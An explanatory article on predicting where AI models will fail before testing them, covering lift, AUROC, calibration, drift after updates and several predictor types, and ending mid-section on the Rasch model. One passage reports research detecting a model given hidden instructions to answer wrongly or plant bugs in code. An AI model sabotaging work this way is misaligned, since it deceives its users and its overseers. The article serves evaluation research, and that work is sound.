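# Predicting where AI models will fail before testing them, and why the predictions go out of date

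## What a failure predictor is and why testers use one

A failure predictor is a model or score that uses little compute to estimate how likely an AI model (the target model) is to fail on an input, before anyone runs the target model on it. An input can be a question to a chatbot, a photograph for a classifier, a stretch of road for a self-driving car or a programming task for an agent. The testers decide what counts as a failure. They run the predictor over a large pool of inputs, sort the pool by predicted risk and test the riskiest inputs first until their budget runs out. This is called prioritized testing.

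Testers hardly need a failure predictor when failures are common, because a few hundred inputs drawn at random give a fair estimate of the failure rate and plenty of failures to study. Rare failures are harder to find and measure this way, and many of the failures that matter for safety are rare.

### What random testing costs

If a target model fails on a share p of its inputs, the chance that n random trials turn up no failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, a model that fails exactly as often as the testers want to rule out has about a 37% chance of getting through 1/p trials without a failure. So 1/p trials is a bare minimum and gives only weak evidence. Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 3/p trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning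 therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact limit for small medical trials, which is 1 − α^(1/n) at a confidence of 1 − α. If seven patients take a treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that it harms the hearing of fewer than 31% of patients.

Seven patients are easy to study, but 31% is a very lax limit. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should release its self-driving car only if the car causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident of that from random testing, the company has to drive the car at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 million.

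*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive in real traffic to test their safety. The death rate on US roads is 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles.

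Ten years later, the distance no longer looks absurd. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported in September that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. But driving those miles does not satisfy the formula. Waymo (2026) counts 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, which is a very good record but still includes some of these crashes. Most of the evidence also arrived after release, with the public in and around the cars. And the formula assumes one fixed failure rate over the whole distance, but the rate changes because developers keep updating the software.

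Running a language model costs less than driving a car, but running one on many tasks is still expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running one coding agent on a benchmark of 500 software repairs at $225, or 45 cents a task. At that price, running one version of one agent on 300 million tasks would cost $135 million, and somebody would still have to judge the results that can't be checked automatically.

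A failure predictor reduces the number of trials testers need by directing them to inputs where failures are more common. If failures are ten times as frequent among the inputs it ranks highest, testers can expect their first failure after a tenth as many trials, such as 1,000 instead of the 10,000 needed with random testing. Uesato's team at DeepMind did much better than that with a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. However, the 3/n guarantee no longer covers the whole pool, because a run without failures on the highest-ranked inputs limits the failure rate only for inputs of that sort.

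### Ten questions and two predictors

Suppose a railway has an assistant that answers customers' questions. Testers have ten questions and two failure predictors, A and B, each of which scores every question between 0 and 1. The testers then run the assistant on all ten questions to see how good the scores were.

| Question | Score from A | Score from B | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | wrong |
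| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | right |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | right |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.15 | right |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.10 | right |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.07 | right |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | right |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | right |

Suppose the testers put their cut-off below question 3, so that questions 1 to 3 are flagged and the other seven are unflagged. Two of the three flagged questions fail (67%), compared with three of all ten (30%). Dividing 67 by 30 gives the lift, about 2.2, which means that testing a flagged question is about 2.2 times as likely to find a failure as testing one picked at random. Dividing the share of failures caught (two of three) by the share of inputs flagged (three of ten) gives the same number, and researchers report it both ways. Question 4 also fails, but it is below the cut-off, so testers who could run only three tests would miss it.

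Real lifts are often about this size. Asgari and colleagues had a separate language model judge how hard each repair task in a benchmark looked, and selected the fifth it judged hardest. The agent failed on 53.0% of those tasks, against 27.4% of tasks drawn at random, a lift of 1.9. On a harder benchmark, with a different agent, the figures were 91.7% and 64.5%, a lift of only 1.4. But the highest possible lift there was 1.55, because no group of inputs can fail more than 100% of the time, so lift can never exceed 1 divided by the overall failure rate. Comparing lifts across tests without looking at the overall failure rates can easily lead a tester to pick the wrong predictor.

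Lift also depends on where the testers put the cut-off, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need one. If every failure is paired with every success, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the failure has the higher score. The table gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and the failure has the higher score in all of them except question 4 against question 3, so the AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

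On both measures A and B are identical, because they put the questions in the same order. As probabilities their scores are very different. A's scores add up to 7.25, so anyone who takes them literally expects about seven wrong answers out of ten. B's add up to 3, which is what happened. B also holds up group by group: its average is 0.67 for the flagged questions and 0.14 for the unflagged ones, matching the observed rates of two in three and one in seven. A's averages are 0.90 and 0.65. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates is calibration. B has it and A does not. (Ten inputs are far too few to check calibration in practice. The numbers here match because the example is made up.)

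Failure predictors commonly rank tests well but give inaccurate probabilities. This happens because good models rarely fail, so developers often train the predictor on data with more failures than the target model will produce. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on earlier, weaker versions of the system under test, and it typically overestimated the risk. Such overestimates don't affect the choice of the next test, which depends only on the ranking, but they cause errors when someone uses the scores to forecast how many failures users will meet or to decide whether the risk is below a limit.

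### Two traditions

Software engineers were predicting failures long before there were chatbots to test. In defect prediction, they train a model on a project's past bugs and use it to rank files, or single changes to the code, so that reviewers can look at the riskiest first. Early predictors mostly ranked files, using measures such as length, complexity and the number of past bugs. But a warning about a file can arrive a year after the edit that broke it, when nobody remembers why the code was written that way. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), therefore ranked changes as developers submitted them, using features such as the number of files touched, the lines added and the developer's experience. With a fifth of the effort needed to review every change, reviewers could find 35% of the changes that introduced bugs.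 Because people edit a code base every day, researchers in this field soon had to ask how long a predictor stays good.

Test prioritization for neural networks grew out of a different problem, the time people spend labelling test inputs. An image classifier can sort 10,000 photographs in seconds, but a person has to look at them to find the ones it got wrong. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposed looking first at the inputs on which the network is least decided. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and the DeepGini score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of these probabilities. With three classes, an output of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64, so a person would check that input before one with an output of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which scores 0.34. The score is useful for ranking inputs, but it is not the probability of an error. Even if the network's probabilities were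 exactly right, its chance of error on the second input would be 1 minus the top probability, or 0.2. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) confirmed DeepGini's advantage over more elaborate methods with 32,200 trained networks, and found that ranking by the top probability alone worked equally well.

Researchers are still developing new methods, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares its own with 22 others. But most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. When Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated the comparisons on 17 language models that classify code, in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, only some of the established results held.

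DeepGini also has to run the network on every input before it can rank any of them. Feng's team considered that computation negligible compared with labelling, which is true for a small image classifier. But for an agent that works on a task for an hour, running it accounts for most of the cost of testing. Newer predictors therefore work before the model answers. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predict a language model's errors from how improbable the words of the input are. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at an early layer, after the model has read the prompt but before it starts to answer. On prompts with corrupted text, the tenth that the classifier scored as riskiest contained 16.4% to 33.4% of all failures, about 1.6 to 3.3 times the share expected in a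 random tenth.

### What can change after the predictor is built

All these predictors estimate the same quantity, which one can write as

P(fail | x, v),

the probability of failure given the input x and the version v of the target model. The overall failure rate is the average of this quantity over the inputs that occur, each weighted by how often it occurs:

overall rate = Σ P(x) · P(fail | x, v), summed over all inputs x.

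On the right-hand side, the mix of inputs can change, and so can the chance of failure on each input. Suppose the railway's assistant gets only questions about timetables and refunds. The predictor has learned that refund questions are risky and flags all of them.

| Situation | Share of refund questions | Failures on timetables | Failures on refunds | Overall failure rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
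| Ordinary week, old version | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| Week of storms, old version | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary week, retrained version | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.8% | 0.7 |
| Ordinary week, version twice as reliable | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 1.4% | 3.6 |

The week of storms is an input shift. Trains stop running, customers ask for refunds, and the overall failure rate nearly doubles even though the assistant hasn't changed. Everything the predictor has learned is still true, but its lift halves because so many randomly chosen questions are now about refunds that flagging refund questions gains less.

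Retraining has produced concept drift, a change in the chance of failure on the same input. The developers fixed the model's answers about refunds but made its answers about timetables slightly worse. The overall failure rate is still 2.8%, so a manager who watches only that number won't notice the change. Testers who follow the predictor now check the safer questions, and would find more failures by picking questions at random.

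In the last row, only the overall failure rate changes. The new version fails half as often on every question. Strictly, this is also concept drift, because the chance of failure on each input has changed, but it deserves a separate name because it does so little damage. The order of the inputs and the lift stay the same, but the predicted probabilities are now twice as high as they should be. Uesato and colleagues describe the ideal case as a product, P(fail | x, v) = g(x) · h(v), where g is how hard the input is and h is how fragile the version is. As long as the product holds, a predictor that has h badly wrong will still choose the same tests.

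The product is unlikely to hold exactly, because a real update makes some inputs safer and others riskier, and it usually arrives while the mix of inputs is also changing. Testers can fit a predictor only to failures they have already seen, which come from an earlier version, v1, but they use it to choose tests for the next version, v2. They are therefore using an estimate of P(fail | x, v1) in place of P(fail | x, v2). The value of prioritized testing depends on how well this substitution works after developers retrain or patch the model, or after attackers change their methods.

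## Choosing what the predictor reads

How much accuracy a predictor loses when developers update the target model depends partly on what the predictor reads. The text of a question stays the same across versions, but the target's internal state changes every time developers retrain it. Only testers who hold the model's weights can read that internal state. Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, a service that takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the words.

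### Ratings of what a question demands

A tester who has only the text of a question can rate how hard it is, and in what way. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 scoring guides for this. Eleven cover skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what another person believes, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains (for example, ten easy sums that all have to be right), which can make it harder without demanding more skill. The scales run from 0 to "5 or more", and about a tenth as many people should be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below. A 19th score records how hard the answer is to guess.

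GPT-4o rates each question on each scale using a separate prompt, which came to 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions. Five of the researchers also rated a sample by hand, then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus. GPT-4o agreed with that consensus slightly better (0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect) than the researchers had agreed with one another before the discussion (0.83).

A question's ratings alone can't predict whether a model will answer it correctly, because a question that is hard for one model can be easy for another. The researchers therefore ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer correctly. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only four scales, and that a model can handle levels up to (1, 2, 4, 2) while a question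 demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The question needs level 4 on the second scale, but the model can handle only level 2, so the tester can both predict that the model will probably fail and explain why.

The researchers compared this with two predictors that work from the raw text. One is a language model with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned, and the other is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which are vectors that represent word meanings. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 target models.

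| Predictor | Questions kept back at random | Whole tasks kept back | Whole benchmarks kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and random forest | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings and random forest | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Holding out questions at random makes for an easy test, because the training data then contains many similar questions. On benchmarks that the predictors had never seen, word embeddings did worse than guessing. The ratings did best, and training a random forest on them took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 GPU-hours for the fine-tuned model. The ratings also gave the best-calibrated predictions. On questions held out at random, their probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average.

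Most of the drop on new benchmarks came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think they had too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. If so, the problem has grown since, because newer models are much stronger than o1, and the scales will need harder questions and higher levels.

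The study has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be an AUROC, since the 2025 version of the study gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on randomly held-out questions. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. For example, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

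Running the target on the questions to get training data takes the most computing, and can require thousands of GPU-hours for a large model. A reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same estimates of a model's abilities. Rating a new question takes 18 calls to GPT-4o, which can easily cost more than asking the target if the target is a chatbot and the question is short. The method makes more sense for long agent tasks, or when testers can reuse the ratings many times. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses 16 of the scales to pick small subsets of benchmarks for cheaper testing.

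### Probabilities of the words in the prompt

As a language model processes a prompt, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it. Mi and colleagues use these probabilities to predict errors, on the theory that many errors start with a misreading of the input. Their main measure is surprisal, −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens), so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. They also use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and two measures of their own. One is a version of surprisal with a penalty for high entropy, and the other scores how much each token helps to predict the next. A logistic regression or a small neural network takes the averages and maxima of these measures over the sentence and learns from the target model's past errors.

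The targets were seven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion (B) parameters, which had to interpret figurative language in five benchmarks of idioms, metaphors and metonyms (such as "Washington" for the US government). The study reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that fail) and recall (the share of failures that the predictor flags). Some scores look very high, such as 98.9 out of 100 for the 1B version of Llama 3.2 on one benchmark of metonyms.

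But that model got 97.8% of the questions wrong. A tester who flags every question has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate p, which gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). For p = 0.978 that is also 98.9. The same calculation for other targets gives a mixed picture:

| Target and benchmark | Error rate | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 from Mi and colleagues' features |
|---|---|---|---|
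| Llama 3.2 1B, metonyms | 97.8% | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, idioms | 43.9% | 61.0 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, idioms | 30.2% | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, idioms | 16.3% | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, metonyms | 37.7% | 54.8 | 40.4 |

The clearest success is the 3B model on idioms, but even there a much simpler measure, the sentence's average log-probability, reached 76.2. For the 14B model, flagging every input does better on four of the five benchmarks. The features may still be useful for larger models, because F1 depends on the cut-off. If a model rarely fails, a predictor can rank its inputs well and still flag too few of them to get a good F1. An AUROC would measure the ranking itself, but the study doesn't report one.

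Adding features for the phrase in question and the words around it improved predictions for larger models. For the 7B version of Qwen2.5 on metonyms, this raised F1 from 8.4 to 38.6. However, someone has to mark the phrase first, because ordinary prompts don't come with these marks as the benchmarks do.

The method takes little compute because the target only processes the prompt and doesn't answer it, though the score for how much a token helps to predict the next one takes some extra passes. In principle the method works through any API that returns probabilities for the prompt, but Mi and colleagues tried it only on open models.

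### Answers to follow-up questions

A tester who can't get probabilities for the prompt can ask the model more questions. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, fit a linear model that predicts whether the original answer was correct, using the probabilities of the language model's responses to follow-up questions as features. A follow-up might ask whether the model is confident in its answer, with the probability of "yes" as the feature. This feature is useful if the probability differs between right and wrong answers, even if the "yes" itself isn't true.

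On question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, predictors that read a model's responses to follow-ups sometimes did better than linear predictors with access to the model's internals. This is surprising because the internals produce those responses. A likely reason is that a linear predictor can extract only simple patterns from the internal state, while the model does a lot of further computation when it responds to a follow-up.

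Follow-up questions have a big drawback for prioritized testing: the target has to answer first, so they can't save the hour that an agent spends on a task. They can still reduce the work of judging the results if testers send only the most doubtful answers to a human expert.

Sam and colleagues could also tell language models apart by their responses, which helps to catch a company that sells access to one model and serves another. Because models answer the same follow-up questions differently, a predictor fitted to one model's responses may not work for the next model.

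### Activations before the answer

Testers who have the target model's weights can read its activations, the vector of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A linear probe has its own weights w, one for each number in the activation vector h at one layer and one token. The probe's score is the dot product w·h, which a standard formula turns into a probability.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes to the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. They had each model attempt mathematics and programming problems several times (five for the largest model, up to 50 for smaller ones) and recorded whether it succeeded. They then tried every layer and several token positions, and kept the probe that worked best on a separate set of problems.

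The largest model they tested was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with a setting for how long it reasons. Averaged over three sets of math problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length. This makes sense, because the outcome of thousands of tokens of reasoning depends on steps the model hadn't yet taken when the probe measured it.

The average exaggerates the drop, however. One of the three sets, the AIME 2025 competition, has only 30 problems. With long reasoning the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC for that set (0.375) depends on two failures. On the largest set, MATH, with 5,000 test problems, AUROC stayed at about 0.85. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the average to 0.76, recovering most of the loss, but that gain comes entirely from the same two failures. On the other two sets, the network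 did worse than the linear probe. There is better evidence of a real decline in a fourth set, with 2,975 test problems from the AMC, an American school competition, where AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

The AMC problems also have difficulty scores based on how students did, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could compare what is hard for people with what is hard for a model. A probe recovered the students' difficulty from the activations with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned longer, the correlation between the difficulty the probe predicted for the model and the students' difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did.

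So testers who start with the problems that people find hard will increasingly test the wrong ones. Starting with the problems on which the model writes the most doesn't help either, because GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. The scales of Zhou and colleagues may have the same problem, because their levels depend on how many people could answer. Their random forest can partly correct for this because it learns from the target model's actual results, but it can only use distinctions that the scales record.

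Access to a model's weights doesn't always improve predictions much. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a simple model that uses only the words of the problem and counts rare words more heavily. On programming problems, the probe was better for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (0.91 against 0.86) and slightly worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (0.81 against 0.83).

A probe takes little compute to run because the target only has to process the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each MATH problem to whichever of five models and settings offered the best trade-off between predicted success and price. This cost $12.56, including the cost of having all five process every prompt, and matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B with long reasoning, which cost $40.

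Probes can also predict failures on damaged prompts. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* covers five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and four types of damage: missing words, replaced words, scrambled spelling and irrelevant sentences. A probe on the first layer had an average AUROC of 0.78, so the model could stop computing after one of its dozens of layers. Between 57.6% and 76.6% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth failed, compared with 100% for a perfect predictor. That tenth contained the 16.4% to 33.4% of all failures mentioned earlier.

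These figures combine results from lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so part of the probe's accuracy may come from measuring how damaged a prompt is. A tester could often measure that with a spell checker.

### The geometry of internal states

A probe needs labelled failures to learn which direction in the activations is associated with failure. Geometric measures instead compare two internal states. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* compares the states produced by a damaged prompt and its clean original, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

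In a small transformer trained on number sequences, the cosine stayed near 0.95 through all layers when the model succeeded despite the damage, and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. Used as the only feature, the cosine predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95 among prompts with the same amount of damage, so the amount of damage can't explain this result. The cosine was a weaker predictor in the five full-size language models, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where successes and failures often had similar cosines and ordinary linear probes did better.

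The study also measures curvature. Let h be the clean state, e the difference between the damaged state and the clean one, and g the score that the model gives to a chosen output token. If the model responded in a straight line, moving a fraction α of the way towards the damaged state would change g by α∇g·e. The measure is how far the real change departs from this:

error = |g(h + αe) − g(h) − α∇g·e|

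In the full-size models, the error for failed prompts was about twice that for successful ones a quarter of the way along, and about four times at the full distance. The growing ratio suggests that failed prompts both land further away and reach a region where the model responds more erratically. The study uses this to explain failures but doesn't test how well it ranks inputs.

Both measures need a clean copy of the prompt, which isn't available when a real user sends a garbled message. Testers who damage the prompts themselves have the clean copies, so the measures could help them choose which robustness tests to run in full.

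### What a new version leaves intact

The accuracy figures below come from different questions, targets and kinds of failure, so they can't show which predictor is best.

| What the predictor uses | Access needed | Cost per input | Reported accuracy | After the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question | Text only | 18 calls to a rating model | AUROC 0.84, or 0.75 on new benchmarks | Ratings stay the same; refit the random forest |
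| Prompt probabilities | Probabilities for prompt tokens | About one pass over the prompt | F1 of 79.8 against 61.0 for flagging everything in the best case, often no gain | Recompute the features; recheck the classifier |
| Follow-up answers | Responses with probabilities | A full answer and the follow-ups | Sometimes better than linear predictors on internals | Ask again; refit |
| Activations | Weights | One pass over the prompt, or one layer | AUROC 0.64 to 0.78 on mathematics, 0.78 on damaged prompts | Refit |
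| Geometry | Weights and a clean copy of the prompt | Two passes, more for curvature | AUROC 0.80 to 0.95 in a small model, weaker in full-size ones | Recompute; recheck the cut-off |

Probes depend most on the model version because their weights apply to particular numbers inside the model, called activations, and retraining can change what those numbers represent. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the first was high on questions it gets wrong. The probe would learn the weights (1, 0), and a risky question with activations (3, 0) would score 3. After retraining, the model might carry the same information in the second activation. The same question would then produce (0, 3), and the old probe would give it a score of 0 with no sign that anything was wrong. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't be applied.

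The old probe might still work after a small patch to the model, but testers can find out only by running the new version on questions with known answers, and they could use those results to refit the probe anyway. The refitted probe may not be as accurate as the old one. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted separate probes to four models built on the same 7B base, and the probes' AUROCs on MATH ranged from 0.74 to 0.85.

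A rating of the question doesn't involve the target model, so it stays valid after an update. Only the random forest, which links the ratings to one model's failures, goes out of date. Until testers have results from the new version, they can still run the old forest, and its inputs at least mean the same thing as before. Surprisal and cosine values change with the model, but 3 bits of surprisal means a probability of 1/8 in any version, so a classifier fitted to the old version might still work on the new one.

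### Wrong answers and harmful ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers to questions with a known right answer. Zhou and colleagues left out questions without one. They also had to drop the 0.9% of their questions for which GPT-4o gave no usable rating, some of which OpenAI's moderation filters had blocked. Dangerous requests would probably trigger the filters far more often, so testers would need a model without such filters to rate those requests.

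The result closest to harmful behaviour comes from Sam and colleagues. They used responses to follow-up questions to distinguish a normal model from one with hidden instructions to answer incorrectly or put bugs into code. This could help detect a sabotaged model, but safety testers usually need to know which inputs will cause harmful behaviour in a model that nobody told to misbehave.

Difficulty ratings are poorly suited to predicting when a model will give harmful help. A model usually gets a physics problem wrong because the problem demands more than it can do, but a model that helps someone make a poison has the ability, and a more capable model may give more dangerous help. Zhou and colleagues suggest that other researchers write scales for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

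Probes and follow-up questions don't assume that failures come from difficulty, so testers could train them on harmful outputs just as they do on wrong answers. The obstacle is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may produce very few harmful outputs. With two failures among 30 inputs, as in the AIME results, moving one failure from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 0.5.

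## Checking a predictor before relying on it

A failure predictor can get a high AUROC just by learning which questions are hard for every model. Its training data may also have included results from after the date when testers would have needed the predictions. And a predictor that ranks a whole pool of inputs well may still put few failures among those that testers have the capacity to run. Testers can check for all three problems, mostly with data they already have.

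### Comparing it with difficulty alone

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, start with an imaginary coding agent. Half of its tasks are easy, and it solves them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it solves them 10% of the time. Within each half, chance alone determines which runs fail. A score that records only whether a task is hard has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it doesn't predict which of two runs of the same task will fail.

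Hard tasks account for 90% of the failures, and easy tasks for 90% of the successes. If someone draws one failure and one success at random, there is a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance that the failure comes from a hard task and the success from an easy one, in which case the score ranks them correctly. There is a 0.18 chance that both come from the same kind of task, which is a tie and counts as half. The total is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. No predictor that works before the run can do better here, because the remaining variation in outcomes is random.

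*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two repairs to Django, a web framework. An agent tried each repair ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.5, no better than chance, within either task.

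AUROC hides this because almost all the pairs it compares come from different tasks. Over a whole benchmark,

pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC between tasks),

where w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.07%. If one model runs each task only once, as in most tests, w is zero.

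Shi and Assunção then tested real predictors. Their data cover 3,492 runs by seven models, which each tried 500 software repairs once. Of these runs, 994 failed. After 10, 20 or 40 steps, the predictors used the run so far to score how likely it was to fail. The difficulty score used only the share of 16 other models that had failed the same task. The table gives AUROCs for the 2,840 runs still going at step 20. "Within a task" means comparing different models on the same task.

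| Score | All runs | Within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for 16 other models | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Failure rate of the model that ran | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Difficulty and model together | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Predictor that reads the last eight steps | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Predictor that reads the whole run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The predictors' 0.60 within a task mostly reflects which model was running, rather than knowledge of the run. They ranked a pair of models correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, but only 42% of the time when the reverse happened. Adding a predictor's score to difficulty and model ability barely changed the pooled AUROC (−0.001 for the predictor that reads the whole run so far), and the same was true of all 18 predictors that Shi and Assunção tried.

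The gap between 0.92 and 0.62 exaggerates how bad these predictors are. The difficulty score uses 16 models' results on the same tasks, which nobody has for a new task. The predictors were tested on tasks that were new to them and were given neither the task description nor the model's name. A fairer comparison would use difficulty estimated from the task description, and the accuracy of such estimates varies a lot. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got AUROCs of only about 0.60 from the description and the name of the software project, but they cite an earlier predictor that reached 0.79 from the description alone and 0.84 with other features of the task. The finding that the predictors add nothing to difficulty and ability is stronger evidence against them than the gap is.

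These predictors also use data from runs in progress, but prioritized testing needs a score before the run starts. A predictor that uses only the question gives every run of that question the same score, so its within-question result is always 0.5. This doesn't matter to testers who only want to choose questions. For them, it is more useful to check whether the predictor's scores give more information about this target than other models' results do.

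*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some probes were trained to predict a model's errors from its own internal state after it read the question, and others to predict the same errors from a different model's internal state. The probes that used a different model usually did about as well. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one would fail usually applied to the other too. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using a model's own state gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Outsiders who can't read a commercial model's internal state may therefore lose little by probing an open model instead, at least if the two models fail on similar questions.

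Reasoning models need the same check. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 according to how the other attempts at the same problem had gone. Most problems had only one other attempt, but the AUROC was still 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 that researchers report for probes of a model's reasoning. Bulut also rebuilt one of those probes, which reads the internal state after the first four tokens of the answer. It scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within problems, on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. Some signals contain a little information about the attempt itself. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that a confidence measure taken from the model's tokens scores 0.799 overall and 0.583 within questions.

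Differences in ability cause a similar problem when the data come from several target models. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks and estimated each agent's ability. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Using difficulties fitted to the results raised it to 0.937. Testers who train a predictor on the records of several models should therefore calculate AUROC separately for each target model and benchmark.

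### How much is difficulty, and how much is chance

Someone who runs each task once can't tell whether a failure came from a hard task or bad luck. Shi and Assunção therefore did a small pilot with older public data, in which two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) had tried each of 522 software repairs at least four times. Task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and chance differences between runs of the same model on the same task accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better at particular tasks. The general gap in ability between the two models explained almost none of the variation. Ability matters more in a larger group, and it explained 2.5% of the variation among the seven newer models and about 10% among 23 models.

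No predictor that works before the run can account for the 42%. It also makes the training data less reliable. If the target fails on an input one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of labeling that input safe, so testers should run at least some inputs repeatedly.

The 4.6% is small but real. When the weaker model did better on a task in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with the 19% expected by chance. However, there were only about 15 such tasks out of 522. Two models from the same family may also share more weaknesses than models from different companies, so the pilot's 4.6% could easily be an underestimate.

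*ReasonBENCH* (2025) divides the variation in reasoning tests differently. It attributes one of the largest shares to particular systems' strengths on particular questions, and only about 1% to differences between repeats. The 1% figure may be less contradictory than it looks, because it seems to measure whether one whole pass through a benchmark went better than another, and luck on single questions would mostly cancel out over a pass. That luck would end up in the quarter of the variation that the study leaves unexplained. But the disagreement about particular strengths remains, so we can't treat 4.6% as a general figure.

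### The Rasch model and a hypothesis about updates

A formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, describes a world with only difficulty, ability and chance:

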